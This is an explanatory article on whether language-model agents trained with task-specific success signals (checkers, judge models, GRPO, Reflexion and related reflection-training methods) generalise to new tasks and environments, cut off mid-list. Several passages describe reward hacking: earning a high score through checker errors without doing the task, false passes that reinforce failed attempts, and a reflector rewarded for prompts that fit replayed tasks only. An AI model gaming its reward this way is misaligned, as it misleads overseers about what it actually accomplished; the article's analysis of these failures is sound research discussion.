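# Whether agents that learn from task-specific success signals can generalise across many task domains

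## What a success signal is and what generalising would mean

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads output from its environment and takes an action, until it stops or runs out of turns. Developers often improve such agents by having them attempt tasks and then feeding back which attempts worked. This feedback, called a success signal, may be as simple as pass or fail, and someone usually has to build a way to produce it separately for each task. Researchers disagree about how far the improvement extends beyond the tasks that had a signal.

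Suppose someone using Ubuntu, a version of Linux, asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb. According to Ubuntu's help page *Notifications and the notification list*, only very important notifications, such as a warning that the battery is critically low, should then pop up on the screen. The rest wait in a list that opens when the user clicks the clock. How could anyone tell whether the agent has turned the setting on?

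A program can check whether Do Not Disturb is on in Ubuntu by running one command, which returns the value of the key "show-banners". The value is "false" when Do Not Disturb is on. A checker is a program like this, written for one task, that reads the end state or the answer and returns a success signal. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 369 computer tasks on Ubuntu, each with its own evaluation script. In one task from the OSWorld documentation, the agent must save an open web page to the desktop as a PDF without margins. Set-up commands open the page in Chrome, a "getter" fetches the file from where it should be, and a "metric" compares it with a PDF made from the same web address. For Do Not Disturb, the getter would run the command and the metric would compare the result with "false".

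A model can instead judge success from the screen. *OS-Wizard* (2026), a paper on agents for specialised software, includes a prompt for this. The model receives screenshots of an Ubuntu desktop from before and after a command, and returns a description of the screen and a verdict of true or false. If it is given an instruction, it must judge the finished outcome, and "intermediate progress is insufficient". A model in this role is called a judge, and "verifier" means either a judge or a checker. A judge is useful because its prompt mentions no particular setting. For example, *DocOS* (2026) records that the chat program Zulip marks Do Not Disturb with a slashed bell. The Ubuntu key is useless there, so someone has to write a new checker, but the judge can keep its prompt if the model can work out what the slashed bell means.

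A person who turned on Do Not Disturb would notice over the next hour that messages had stopped popping up. People also notice when an agent has done what a request literally said but missed its purpose. Coghill (2020), in *Do Not Disturb setting does not persist across login sessions*, reported that Ubuntu 20.04 turned the feature off again at every login. Developers fixed the bug within months, but until then a checker that ran right after the click would have reported success, even though the pop-ups would return at the next login.

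Checkers can also misjudge whether the current task was done. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OSWorld task that asks for "Dim screen when inactive" to be off. The agent changed the setting that controls dimming but was marked as failing because the checker reads the inactivity timeout setting instead. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, found the opposite error in a task where the user wants to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit". The checker passes any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. A success signal is therefore an imperfect measurement of success, and its errors leave room for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task.

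The environment is the software or simulated world in which the agent acts, with its own observations and permitted actions. In OSWorld, the observations are screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the interface, and the actions are mouse and keyboard inputs. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the observations, actions and end state. OSWorld's checkers give a score between 0 and 1 at the last step, regardless of the route the agent took.

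### Three uses of the same signal

The simplest way to use a success signal is to let the agent try again when an attempt fails. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed agents up to five retries on OSWorld, without telling them what had gone wrong. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 64.5%, and that of Kimi K2.5 from 50.8% to 62.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 70.2%, gained only three percentage points. OSWorld's own checkers determined whether each attempt had succeeded, so the same procedure wouldn't work on a task without a checker.

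Developers can also use the signal to choose which attempts a model learns from. They sample many attempts, discard the failures, and fine-tune the model on the rest, which means training it further to reproduce those examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. The failures have no influence on the weights, and one good attempt is enough to learn from. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the business of building training environments, heard that this makes fine-tuning practical where good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

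In reinforcement learning, the signal becomes a reward, a number that determines how much each attempt changes the weights and in which direction. Failed attempts are now useful too, because training can make the actions in them less likely.

These uses differ in when they need a success signal. An agent that relies on retrying needs one for every task it attempts, even after training ends. Filtering and reinforcement learning need one only during training, and the agent then handles new tasks without a signal, using what it has learned.

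### How GRPO turns scores into learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Older methods such as PPO train a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, and reward the agent for beating the estimate. GRPO drops the second model and compares attempts with one another. The agent tries the same task G times, each attempt i receives a reward r_i, and the advantage of that attempt is

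A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the steps small, the method caps how much credit one update can gain by changing an action's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at turning on Do Not Disturb and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight, the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.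 (Some software divides by seven instead, which shrinks the numbers slightly and changes nothing else.)

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
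| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if the agent opened two wrong menus before it found the switch, a pass makes those wrong clicks more likely along with the right one. If the checker wrongly passes one of the six failures in the example, the group has three apparent successes, and each gets +1.29, including the false one, so the actions in that failed attempt also become more likely.

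The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for what follows. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the differences and the standard deviation are all zero. Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight succeed. The model learns nothing about the task from such a group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it ("rollout" is another word for an attempt).

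This is a serious limit on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 85% of the time (0.98 to the eighth power). With 64 attempts the figure falls to 27%, and with 128 to 8%. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even a flawless checker doesn't help in a domain where the agent never succeeds. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose performance in a simulated science laboratory stayed near zero through extensive reinforcement learning until they first trained it on expert demonstrations.

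### Four levels of generalisation

"Generalises" can mean at least four things for an agent that has learned from success signals.

1. New tasks in the same environment. After training on Ubuntu requests that include Do Not Disturb, the agent must switch off screen dimming, which it never practised.
2. New task types in the same environment. On the same desktop, with the same mouse and keyboard, the agent now has to fill every blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The domain has changed, a domain being a family of tasks that share tools, kinds of state and goals. The means of seeing and acting have not.
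3. New environments with other observations and actions. An agent that learned to search and click through a simulated web shop moves to a simulated household, where it acts through commands such as "open fridge".
4. Tasks for which no success signal exists. Unit tests can show that a program works, but as one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass them while some make better design trade-offs. No test returns pass or fail for that.

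Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Liu and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as staying in-domain, though a stricter reader could call eBay a new environment. Some builders of coding tasks use "environment" for a single container that holds a single task, so every new bug would count as a new environment even though the agent's tools are identical. The label alone doesn't show how much of what the agent sees and does has changed, which is what matters.

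Improvement on tasks without a signal is also hard to demonstrate, because researchers still need some way to score the attempts. They usually choose tasks that have a checker, withhold it during training, and use it only for the final measurement. Such an experiment can show that an agent improved without a signal, but it is weaker evidence about tasks like good software design, where nobody knows how to write a checker.

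Evidence for one level of generalisation is often cited as evidence for another. Liu and colleagues observe that much of what researchers report as "RL generalization" comes from held-out cases in a task space similar to the training one. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that most evaluations use the same environment for training and testing, and sometimes the same tasks. Terms like "out-of-domain" make the levels easy to confuse. *DeepSeekMath* reports reinforcement learning on questions related to two sets of mathematics problems and treats every other benchmark in its evaluation as out-of-domain. The model improved on all of them, but they also consist of mathematics questions with written answers, so the improvement shows generalisation to new tasks, or at most new task types, on the list above. It is not evidence that an agent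 trained in a web shop can handle household tasks.

### The question, stated precisely

Asking whether learning from success signals generalises runs together a claim about a method and a claim about a skill.

GRPO is a very general method. Its formula contains nothing specific to mathematics or Ubuntu, and Xi and colleagues apply it to shopping, search, household chores and games. However, each application needs its own source of rewards. Training an agent to use Zulip this way requires Zulip tasks with Zulip checkers, and Barber and Denain heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A method can therefore work in every domain where people try it and still require spending on new checkers for each one.

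The claim about skill concerns what an agent can do after training. If an agent has learned from checkers on Ubuntu and never received a signal from a Zulip task, is it better at Zulip than it was before? It may have picked up habits that work anywhere, such as looking at the screen again before declaring a task finished, or it may have learned only where to find Ubuntu's settings. A general training method could produce either result, so finding out requires measuring the same agent's success rate on tasks that contributed no signal, both before and after training, and stating which level those tasks belong to.

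Judge models complicate this division. If one model could score attempts in any software, a new domain would not need new checkers, and an agent could keep learning wherever it was used. It would then be uncertain whether the judge's scores were correct in programs where nobody had tested them.

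## Reflexion: retrying after a written reflection on failure

An agent that retries a task without knowing what went wrong succeeds only if it happens to act differently. Reflexion, a method from 2023, adds a step between attempts: the model writes a short account of its mistake and reads it before starting again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, presented this as reinforcement learning in words, because the text takes the place of changes to the model's weights. Later methods still use it as a point of comparison. The loop works like this:

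1. The actor, a language model with instructions for the task, makes an attempt. The record of that attempt serves as its short-term memory.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a rule, a comparison with a known answer, a set of software tests or a judge model.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
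4. The program stores the reflection in a longer-lasting memory, which usually holds one to three of them, and resets the environment.
5. The actor tries again with the stored reflections in its prompt. The loop stops when the evaluator passes an attempt or the budget of attempts runs out.

A bare "fail" doesn't identify the action that caused the failure. A reflection can single out one action and propose a replacement.

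### A mug and a desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues print the record of an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent searched the drawers, then picked up a mug from desk 1. That desk also held a desk lamp, but the agent began planning a search for one. At desk 2 it wrote that it had found a lamp, but that desk held only an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It tried twice to use the lamp, nothing happened, and the attempt failed.

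In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that it would go first to desk 1, where the lamp was. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

The diagnosis was partly wrong. The successful attempt still dealt with the mug first and the lamp second, so the order hadn't been the problem. Knowing where the lamp stood in this particular room is what helped.

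### Where the signal came from

Shinn and colleagues tested the loop in three main domains, each with its own source of success signals.

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has gone wrong. Reflexion therefore uses a hand-written rule under which the agent stops and reflects if it has repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. Reflexion also tried using a language model to decide when to reflect. With the hand-written rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of learning, 22 percentage points more than an agent that reset and retried under the same rule but wrote no reflections.

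HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program checked whether the agent's answer exactly matched the reference answer. The agent learned the result but never saw the reference answer.

For programming problems, the model wrote its own unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values. It used up to six per problem. The benchmarks' own tests were used only for the final score.

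| Test | Signal between attempts | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | Completion status plus the rule | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with Wikipedia search | Exact match with the reference answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust, 50 hardest problems | Tests the model wrote | 60.0% | 68.0% |
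| MBPP, Python | Tests the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests the model wrote | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode hard problems, Python | Tests the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Reflexion's only loss, on MBPP in Python, came from an unreliable success signal. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval in Python. In those cases the agent stopped too early and submitted faulty code.

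Another experiment removed the success signal (the tests) and the reflections in turn. On the 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. When it reflected without running any tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no way to identify the programs that already worked and made harmful edits to them. When it ran tests but wrote no reflections, it stayed at 60%. With both tests and reflections, it solved 68%.

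Reflexion did little for web shopping. In WebShop, a simulated store, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. They explained that ALFWorld shows the agent which actions are possible and Wikipedia searches tolerate loose wording, whereas a shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly. The agent therefore has to try very different searches, and its reflections didn't lead it to do so.

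That failure turned out to depend on the model. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave three newer models six attempts at each of 100 WebShop goals. GPT-5.4 nano solved 39% of the goals with plain retrying and 55% with Reflexion, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 45% to 51%. GLM-4.7-FlashX did worse with Reflexion, dropping from 50% to 46%.

### Structured reflection on simple web pages

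Li, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to computer use in *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on 43 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small web pages with goals such as finding an item in a nested menu. They gave the agent no worked examples.

Five outcomes trigger a reflection and a retry:

- the page has returned to an earlier state (a cycle);
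- the last action changed nothing;
- the program couldn't carry out the action;
- the agent stopped before the task was finished;
- the agent finished but got the task wrong.

A program can detect the first two in any web application by comparing the page's code before and after an action. The last one and the verdict "correct", which ends the loop, both require MiniWoB++ to check the goal of the specific task. So this agent got part of its signal without a task-specific checker, but it needed one to establish that it had succeeded.

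Li and colleagues found that reflections stored as plain text worked poorly. The model could repeat the mistake it had just described, fail to get back to the step where the correction applied, or alternate between two wrong actions. Their program therefore stores each correction as the wrong action and its replacement, filed under the step number. On the next attempt, the program replays the earlier steps, forces the replacement, and lets the model plan the rest. If clicking an element has already failed at that step, the program removes the element's identifier from the page description, so the model can still read about the element but can't easily click it. When the model corrects an early step, the program deletes the corrections for all later ones.

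Retrying helped most on tasks that spread over several screens. On 11 of these, the success rate rose from 73.5% on the first attempt to 87.3% within five attempts. Success on the search-engine task rose from 20% to 72%, while a social-media task stayed at 84%. The ten tasks that need a single click or entry had little room to improve, and their success rate rose from 96.4% to 99.6% within three attempts. CC-Net, a model trained on human demonstrations, scored 97.2% on the same 11 multi-screen tasks.

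### The arithmetic of retrying

Let p be the share of tasks an agent gets right on the first attempt, and q the share of its failures that retrying rescues. With a reliable checker, the agent keeps every success and retries only the failures, so

accuracy with a checker = p + (1 − p)q

For the multi-screen tasks, p is 0.735 and the final accuracy is 0.873, so q is about 0.52. The same calculation gives a q of 0.16 for GPT-5's blind retries on OSWorld. Because q can't be negative, accuracy never falls, so even random variation between attempts looks like learning.

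To credit reflection with an improvement, researchers have to compare its q with the q of plain retrying. Bai and colleagues did this on ALFWorld with GPT-4o mini, which failed 58 of the 134 tasks on the first attempt. Over five more attempts, it solved 26 of the failed tasks when it always reread its reflections and 24 when it had no memory. The two sets of tasks were largely different, with 15 solved only with reflections and 13 only without. When the program hid the reflections a quarter of the time, the model solved 33. Bai and colleagues argue that a reflection can point to a useful correction but can also keep later attempts following a wrong explanation. On HotpotQA the two methods were also close, and the model solved 13 of 64 failed questions with reflections and 14 without. In the original HotpotQA experiment, plain retrying had solved none of the failed questions, which made reflection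 look much more valuable.

Models also struggle to act on a reflection when they are told that they failed. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions under explicit rules, told them which ones were invalid, and had them reflect and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first, so the paper attributes much of the gain to chance.

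Without a checker, the agent doesn't know which attempts to leave alone. If reconsidering spoils a share b of the correct answers,

accuracy without a checker = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)q

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this formula in slightly different notation and measured both shares for 11 models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%. Asked to reconsider, it spoiled 3.2% of its correct answers and rescued 23.9% of its wrong ones:

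0.936 × 0.968 + 0.064 × 0.239 = 0.921

Accuracy fell to 92.1% because the model had far more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix, even though it was seven times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. If a checker had stopped it from changing correct answers, the same fixes would have raised accuracy to 95.1%. Llama 3 8B spoiled a larger share of its correct answers, 8.3%, but it started at 71.0% accuracy and fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

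Reconsidering without a checker helps only if q/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the agent's initial accuracy, q is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and b is the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. At 50% accuracy, q has to be greater than b, and at 90% it has to be more than nine times b.

More rounds of revision don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated revision by assuming that b and q stay constant. Accuracy then approaches q/(q + b), the level at which each round corrects as many answers as it spoils. For GPT-4 Turbo's figures, that limit is 88%, which is below its accuracy before revision. With a perfect checker, b is zero, so the limit is 100% as long as q stays above zero.

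### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the difference in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. One of the three tests, CommonSenseQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

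| Model and test | First answer | After up to two rounds, correct answers supplied | After two rounds, none supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

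Every score rose with the correct answers and fell without them. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. The gain with correct answers also overstates the improvement on this test, because each time the model is told its answer is wrong, it can rule out an option.

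Huang and colleagues criticised Reflexion for using reference answers in this way, because anyone who has the answers doesn't need the model to find them. This objection is fair for the HotpotQA result but weaker for programming, where the model wrote its own tests. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend feedback from running code.

Reflexion can also be an inefficient use of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares methods on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without showing them correct answers. Reflexion did worse than sampling more answers with the same number of tokens. On the smaller model, it never reached the reflection step, because it retries only when the model marks its own answer as wrong.

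Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often check themselves unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of them did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The checking took 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

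An explicit request to revise has mixed effects on such models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often revision rescued wrong answers and spoiled correct ones across 29 open-weight models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K problems correct, then rescued 27 and spoiled 31. Its rescue rate was more than ten times its spoil rate, but it lost accuracy overall because it had far more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to rescue. Many of its reasoning chains hit a length limit, which may have affected both rates. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started lower, at 80%, and gained 6.5 points.

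On harder, more open-ended questions, the main difficulty is finding what is wrong with an answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields, and passed an answer only if it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was shown the checklist but not told which items it had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told exactly which items it had missed. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so this feedback revealed part of the solution as well as whether the answer had passed.

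Huang and colleagues' title is too sweeping for current models, though. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that self-correction produced gains on every benchmark when they pooled results from five models. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. These problems are hard to solve, but an answer is easy to check by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%. On the reasoning and expert-knowledge benchmarks, by contrast, revision turned as many as 13% of all answers from right to wrong. When a model can carry out the check itself, b falls towards zero and the second formula becomes the first.

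Models from late 2026 still change some correct answers to wrong ones when they review their work. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judge whether errors in a simulator undermine a recommendation based on it, and then review their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

### What the memory holds

The useful information in the household agent's memory was that the lamp was on desk 1. That information would be useless in another room, and possibly harmful. Li and colleagues' corrections are even narrower, since each names a step number and an element on a particular page.

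In Bai and colleagues' tests, the WebShop agent retried the same shopping goal, but the MiniWoB agent got a fresh version of the same kind of page each time, so only a lesson about the task type could help. Reflexion had a small effect on MiniWoB. It scored 1.6 and 3.4 points higher than plain retrying with two models, and 1.3 points lower with the third. However, plain retrying already solved more than 80% of the MiniWoB tasks, which left less room to improve than on WebShop.

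Reflexion doesn't carry lessons from one task to the next, even when they would apply more widely. Shinn and colleagues' agent gathered its reflections on one task at a time, and Bai and colleagues emptied the memory before every new case. The model's weights don't change either, so after all 134 household tasks the agent would begin another with the same model and an empty memory. Some later methods do carry notes from task to task, and others train the model to reflect better, which changes its weights.

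## Training a model to reflect better: Reflect, Retry, Reward and In-context Training

A reflection is useful if it improves the next attempt, so the success signal that scores an attempt can also score the reflection before it. Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*, trained a separate model, called a reflector, this way. Its reward was the score of the next attempt minus the score of the failed one, a design they took from Retroformer (2023). They also trained the agent, first on examples from a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. On ALFWorld's 134 household tasks, the original Llama 7B solved 12 at the first attempt and another 17 of the remaining 122 after reflecting and retrying. After training, it solved 111 at the first attempt and 19 of the remaining 23 after reflecting and retrying.

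The share of failures corrected therefore rose from 14% to 83%. However, the reflector had been trained on ALFWorld, so it may have learned how to diagnose mistakes in general, or only what usually goes wrong in ALFWorld.

### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, tried to teach diagnosis in general by rewarding the reflection and not the answer that follows it. Their method uses one model throughout:

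1. The model attempts a task, and a checker passes or fails the answer. If it passes, nothing more happens.
2. If it fails, a prompt tells the model so and asks it for a short explanation of what went wrong, to help it do better next time.
3. The model attempts the same task again with its reflection in view.
4. If the second attempt passes, training rewards the reflection.

Reflect, Retry, Reward trains the model with GRPO, which compares several reflections on the same failure and makes the ones that led to a pass more likely. Bensal and colleagues set the advantage to zero for every token outside the reflection, including those in the successful second answer. They wanted the model "to learn how to self-reflect more generally", and rewarding correct answers would have trained it on the particular task.

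Reflect, Retry, Reward reports two experiments. In the first, the model receives a request and a list of up to eight software tools, and has to write a function call that names the right tool and fills in its parameters. A call passes only if it exactly matches a reference answer from the APIGen dataset.

The second experiment uses Countdown puzzles, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. In one puzzle, the target is 76 and the numbers are 4, 73, 4 and 23. The equation 4 × (23 − 4) equals 76 but leaves out the 73, so the checker rejects it. A correct solution is 4 × (4 × 23 − 73). The checker needs no reference answer because it evaluates the equation and compares the result with the puzzle's target.

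To save time, Bensal and colleagues had each model answer every question up to 64 times and trained it only on those it got wrong at least once. Llama 3.1 8B needed only 100 training steps and fewer than 2,000 different requests to learn function calling.

### How many failures the retries rescued

The scores below come from 12,000 function calls and 15,000 puzzles that were not in the training data. The rescue rate is the share of first-attempt failures that the second attempt fixes, calculated from the two accuracies.

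| Model | Before training, first → second attempt | Failures rescued | After training, first → second attempt | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function calling** | | | | |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 32.6% → 34.8% | 3% | 48.6% → 52.9% | 8% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 66.4% → 69.4% | 9% | 72.2% → 77.3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% → 70.9% | 17% | 68.7% → 74.9% | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.5% → 50.2% | 5% | 52.9% → 56.0% | 7% |
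| **Countdown** | | | | |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 6.0% → 10.2% | 4% | 34.9% → 45.0% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 18.8% → 29.0% | 13% | 33.9% → 47.3% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.7% → 38.0% | 9% | 41.6% → 50.3% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% → 4.6% | 2% | 8.8% → 17.8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% → 3.0% | 1% | 8.8% → 13.8% | 5% |
| Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% → 31.8% | 7% | 33.3% → 38.6% | 8% |

Before training, Qwen-2 7B failed 33.6% of the function calls on its first attempt and corrected 9% of those failures after reflecting (3.0 percentage points). After training, it failed 27.8% and corrected 18% of those (5.1 points). The share of failures corrected rose for every model in the table, even though the failures left after training were probably harder on average. But Bensal and colleagues did not measure how many failures a retry without reflection would have corrected, so some of the corrections may be due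 to chance variation between attempts.

The second-attempt figures also depend on having a checker when someone uses the model, so that only failed answers get a retry. Anyone can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, but a real user's function-calling request comes without a reference call to compare against. If the trained Qwen-2 7B had to reconsider every call, its accuracy would improve only if it changed fewer than 7% of its correct calls to incorrect ones. The experiment didn't measure that share.

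The most striking comparison in "Reflect, Retry, Reward" depends on allowing a second attempt. When both models have two attempts and a checker, the trained Qwen-2 7B beats the untrained 72-billion-parameter version on function calling, by 77.3% to 76.6%. On the first attempt, the larger model is ahead, by 73.7% to 72.2%. The same reversal happens on Countdown, where the trained Qwen-2.5 7B leads the 72B model by 50.3% to 49.9% after two attempts but trails by 41.6% to 45.2% after one.

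### Did the models learn to reflect in general?

Most of the improvement came from better first attempts, before any reflection. Qwen-2 7B's accuracy after two attempts rose by 7.9 points. Better first attempts alone would have raised it by 5.3 points if the rescue rate had stayed at 9%. This is surprising because training never rewarded a first attempt.

Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting may have improved the models' reasoning more broadly. The training may instead have taught the models about the task itself. A good reflection on a failed function call contains a lot of information about function calls, and training a model to write such reflections changes the same weights that produce its answers. The model could therefore improve at function calling without becoming better at reasoning or at diagnosing mistakes on other tasks.

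Tests on other benchmarks in Reflect, Retry, Reward favour the narrower explanation. After training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5 1.5B gained 28.9 points on first attempts at the puzzles, but its score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 59.4% to 58.0%, and its score on the harder MATH set rose only from 25.5% to 26.3%. A broad improvement in reasoning should have raised these scores more, since both tests also involve arithmetic. Most of the trained models' scores changed by less than a point on these two tests and on two others of general knowledge and common sense. The largest drop was 2.1 points, for Qwen-2.5 7B on GSM8K.

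Bensal and colleagues ran these benchmarks to check that the models hadn't forgotten other skills, and the results show that they forgot little. The benchmarks don't test whether reflection carries over to other tasks, because the models answered without reflecting or retrying. Testing this would require training a model on function calls and measuring its rescue rate on Countdown, or the reverse. The paper leaves transfer between tasks to future work.

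The mistakes that training reduced were also specific to each task. On function calling, Qwen-2 1.5B chose the wrong tool in 21.3% of cases after training, down from 33.9%, but got parameters wrong just as often as before. On Countdown, Qwen-2.5 7B's rate of missing the target fell from 25.4% to 2.7%, but the share of its equations that broke the rule about which numbers to use rose from 39.1% to 55.6%.

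The method also needs a model that can already do some of the task. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't learn to correct its function calls, and models with one billion parameters or fewer were too weak at both answering and reflecting.

### In-context Training: instructions for tasks not yet seen

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, tested transfer directly. Their reflector rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent reads before every task. The agent then gets one attempt at each of several new tasks, instead of a second attempt at the same task. A note that the lamp is on desk 1 would not help there, so the reflector has to write advice that applies to the whole family of tasks.

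The agent, called the actor, and the reflector both start as Qwen2.5 7B. Training changes only the reflector. The procedure, which they call In-context Training, runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts a small batch of tasks of one type, using a plain starting prompt. The batch size, k, is three or five.
2. The reflector reads the prompt and the full trajectories, each labelled as a success or a failure. It writes an analysis and a new prompt.
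3. The program tests the new prompt on a fixed set of validation tasks and remembers the prompt if it is the best so far.
4. The actor attempts k new tasks with the new prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

After ten turns, the program returns the best prompt it found.

To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues replay the batch of tasks that it has just read about. The reward for a new prompt is the actor's average score on those same tasks:

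reward of a new prompt = (1/k) × (sum of the actor's scores on the k previous tasks, using the new prompt)

For each batch, the reflector writes eight candidate prompts. If the actor solves three of five replayed tasks with a prompt, that prompt's reward is 0.6. GRPO then compares the eight rewards.

Replaying old tasks can reward the reflector for writing prompts that help only with those tasks. For example, a prompt that reveals where the lamp was would score well on the replay but be useless afterwards. Shalev and colleagues discourage this by telling the reflector to write for future tasks, but the reward doesn't penalise prompts that ignore this instruction.

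They protected the test itself more firmly. If the reflector had met the same types of task in training, it could have memorised one good prompt for each type and written it out again. They therefore divided the tasks by type:

- In ALFWorld, the reflector trained on placing an object, examining an object under a lamp, cleaning and placing, and heating and placing. The test types were cooling and placing, and placing two objects.
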